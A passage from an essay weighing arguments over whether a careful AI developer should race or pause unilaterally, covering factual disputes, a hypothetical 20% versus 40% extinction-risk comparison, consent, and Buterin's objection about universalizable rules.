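Several of these disputes are about facts. Alexander doubts that others would stop because one company did, and Irving thinks they might. No leading developer has tested this with a full unilateral pause, though one could by giving up part of its lead. The disputes also depend on how much faster alignment research goes with better models. Experiments like those by Chen and colleagues could measure that for problems that researchers can score, but not for the harder ones. No one knows whether a careful company that races makes the others go faster. If it does, Plan C leaves everyone less time, including the people trying to negotiate a pause.

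Other disagreements would remain even with better evidence. Suppose everyone agreed that the careful company's system had a 20% chance of killing everybody and the rival's 40%, and that one of the two would certainly be built. Alexander's reasoning would then support building the careful company's system, because that halves the risk. Someone who believes nobody may knowingly build something that could kill everyone would still refuse. Mowshowitz, who says he doesn't normally reason from fixed moral rules, takes this one seriously. The people who would bear the 20% risk haven't agreed to it, even if the rival's system would be more dangerous.

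Buterin's objection has two parts. He doubts that people in a race can judge reliably whether they are the careful side, which is a claim about human psychology and could be wrong in a particular case. He also thinks people should follow rules that would still work if everyone adopted them, however good their own judgement is. Alexander could reply that such rules also have to work when others break them. Irving's plan partly meets both demands, since every company could adopt it without starting a race, and a company that found that it was the only one pausing could resume development. The plan does not cover what that company should do if it resumes and the alignment research still fails.
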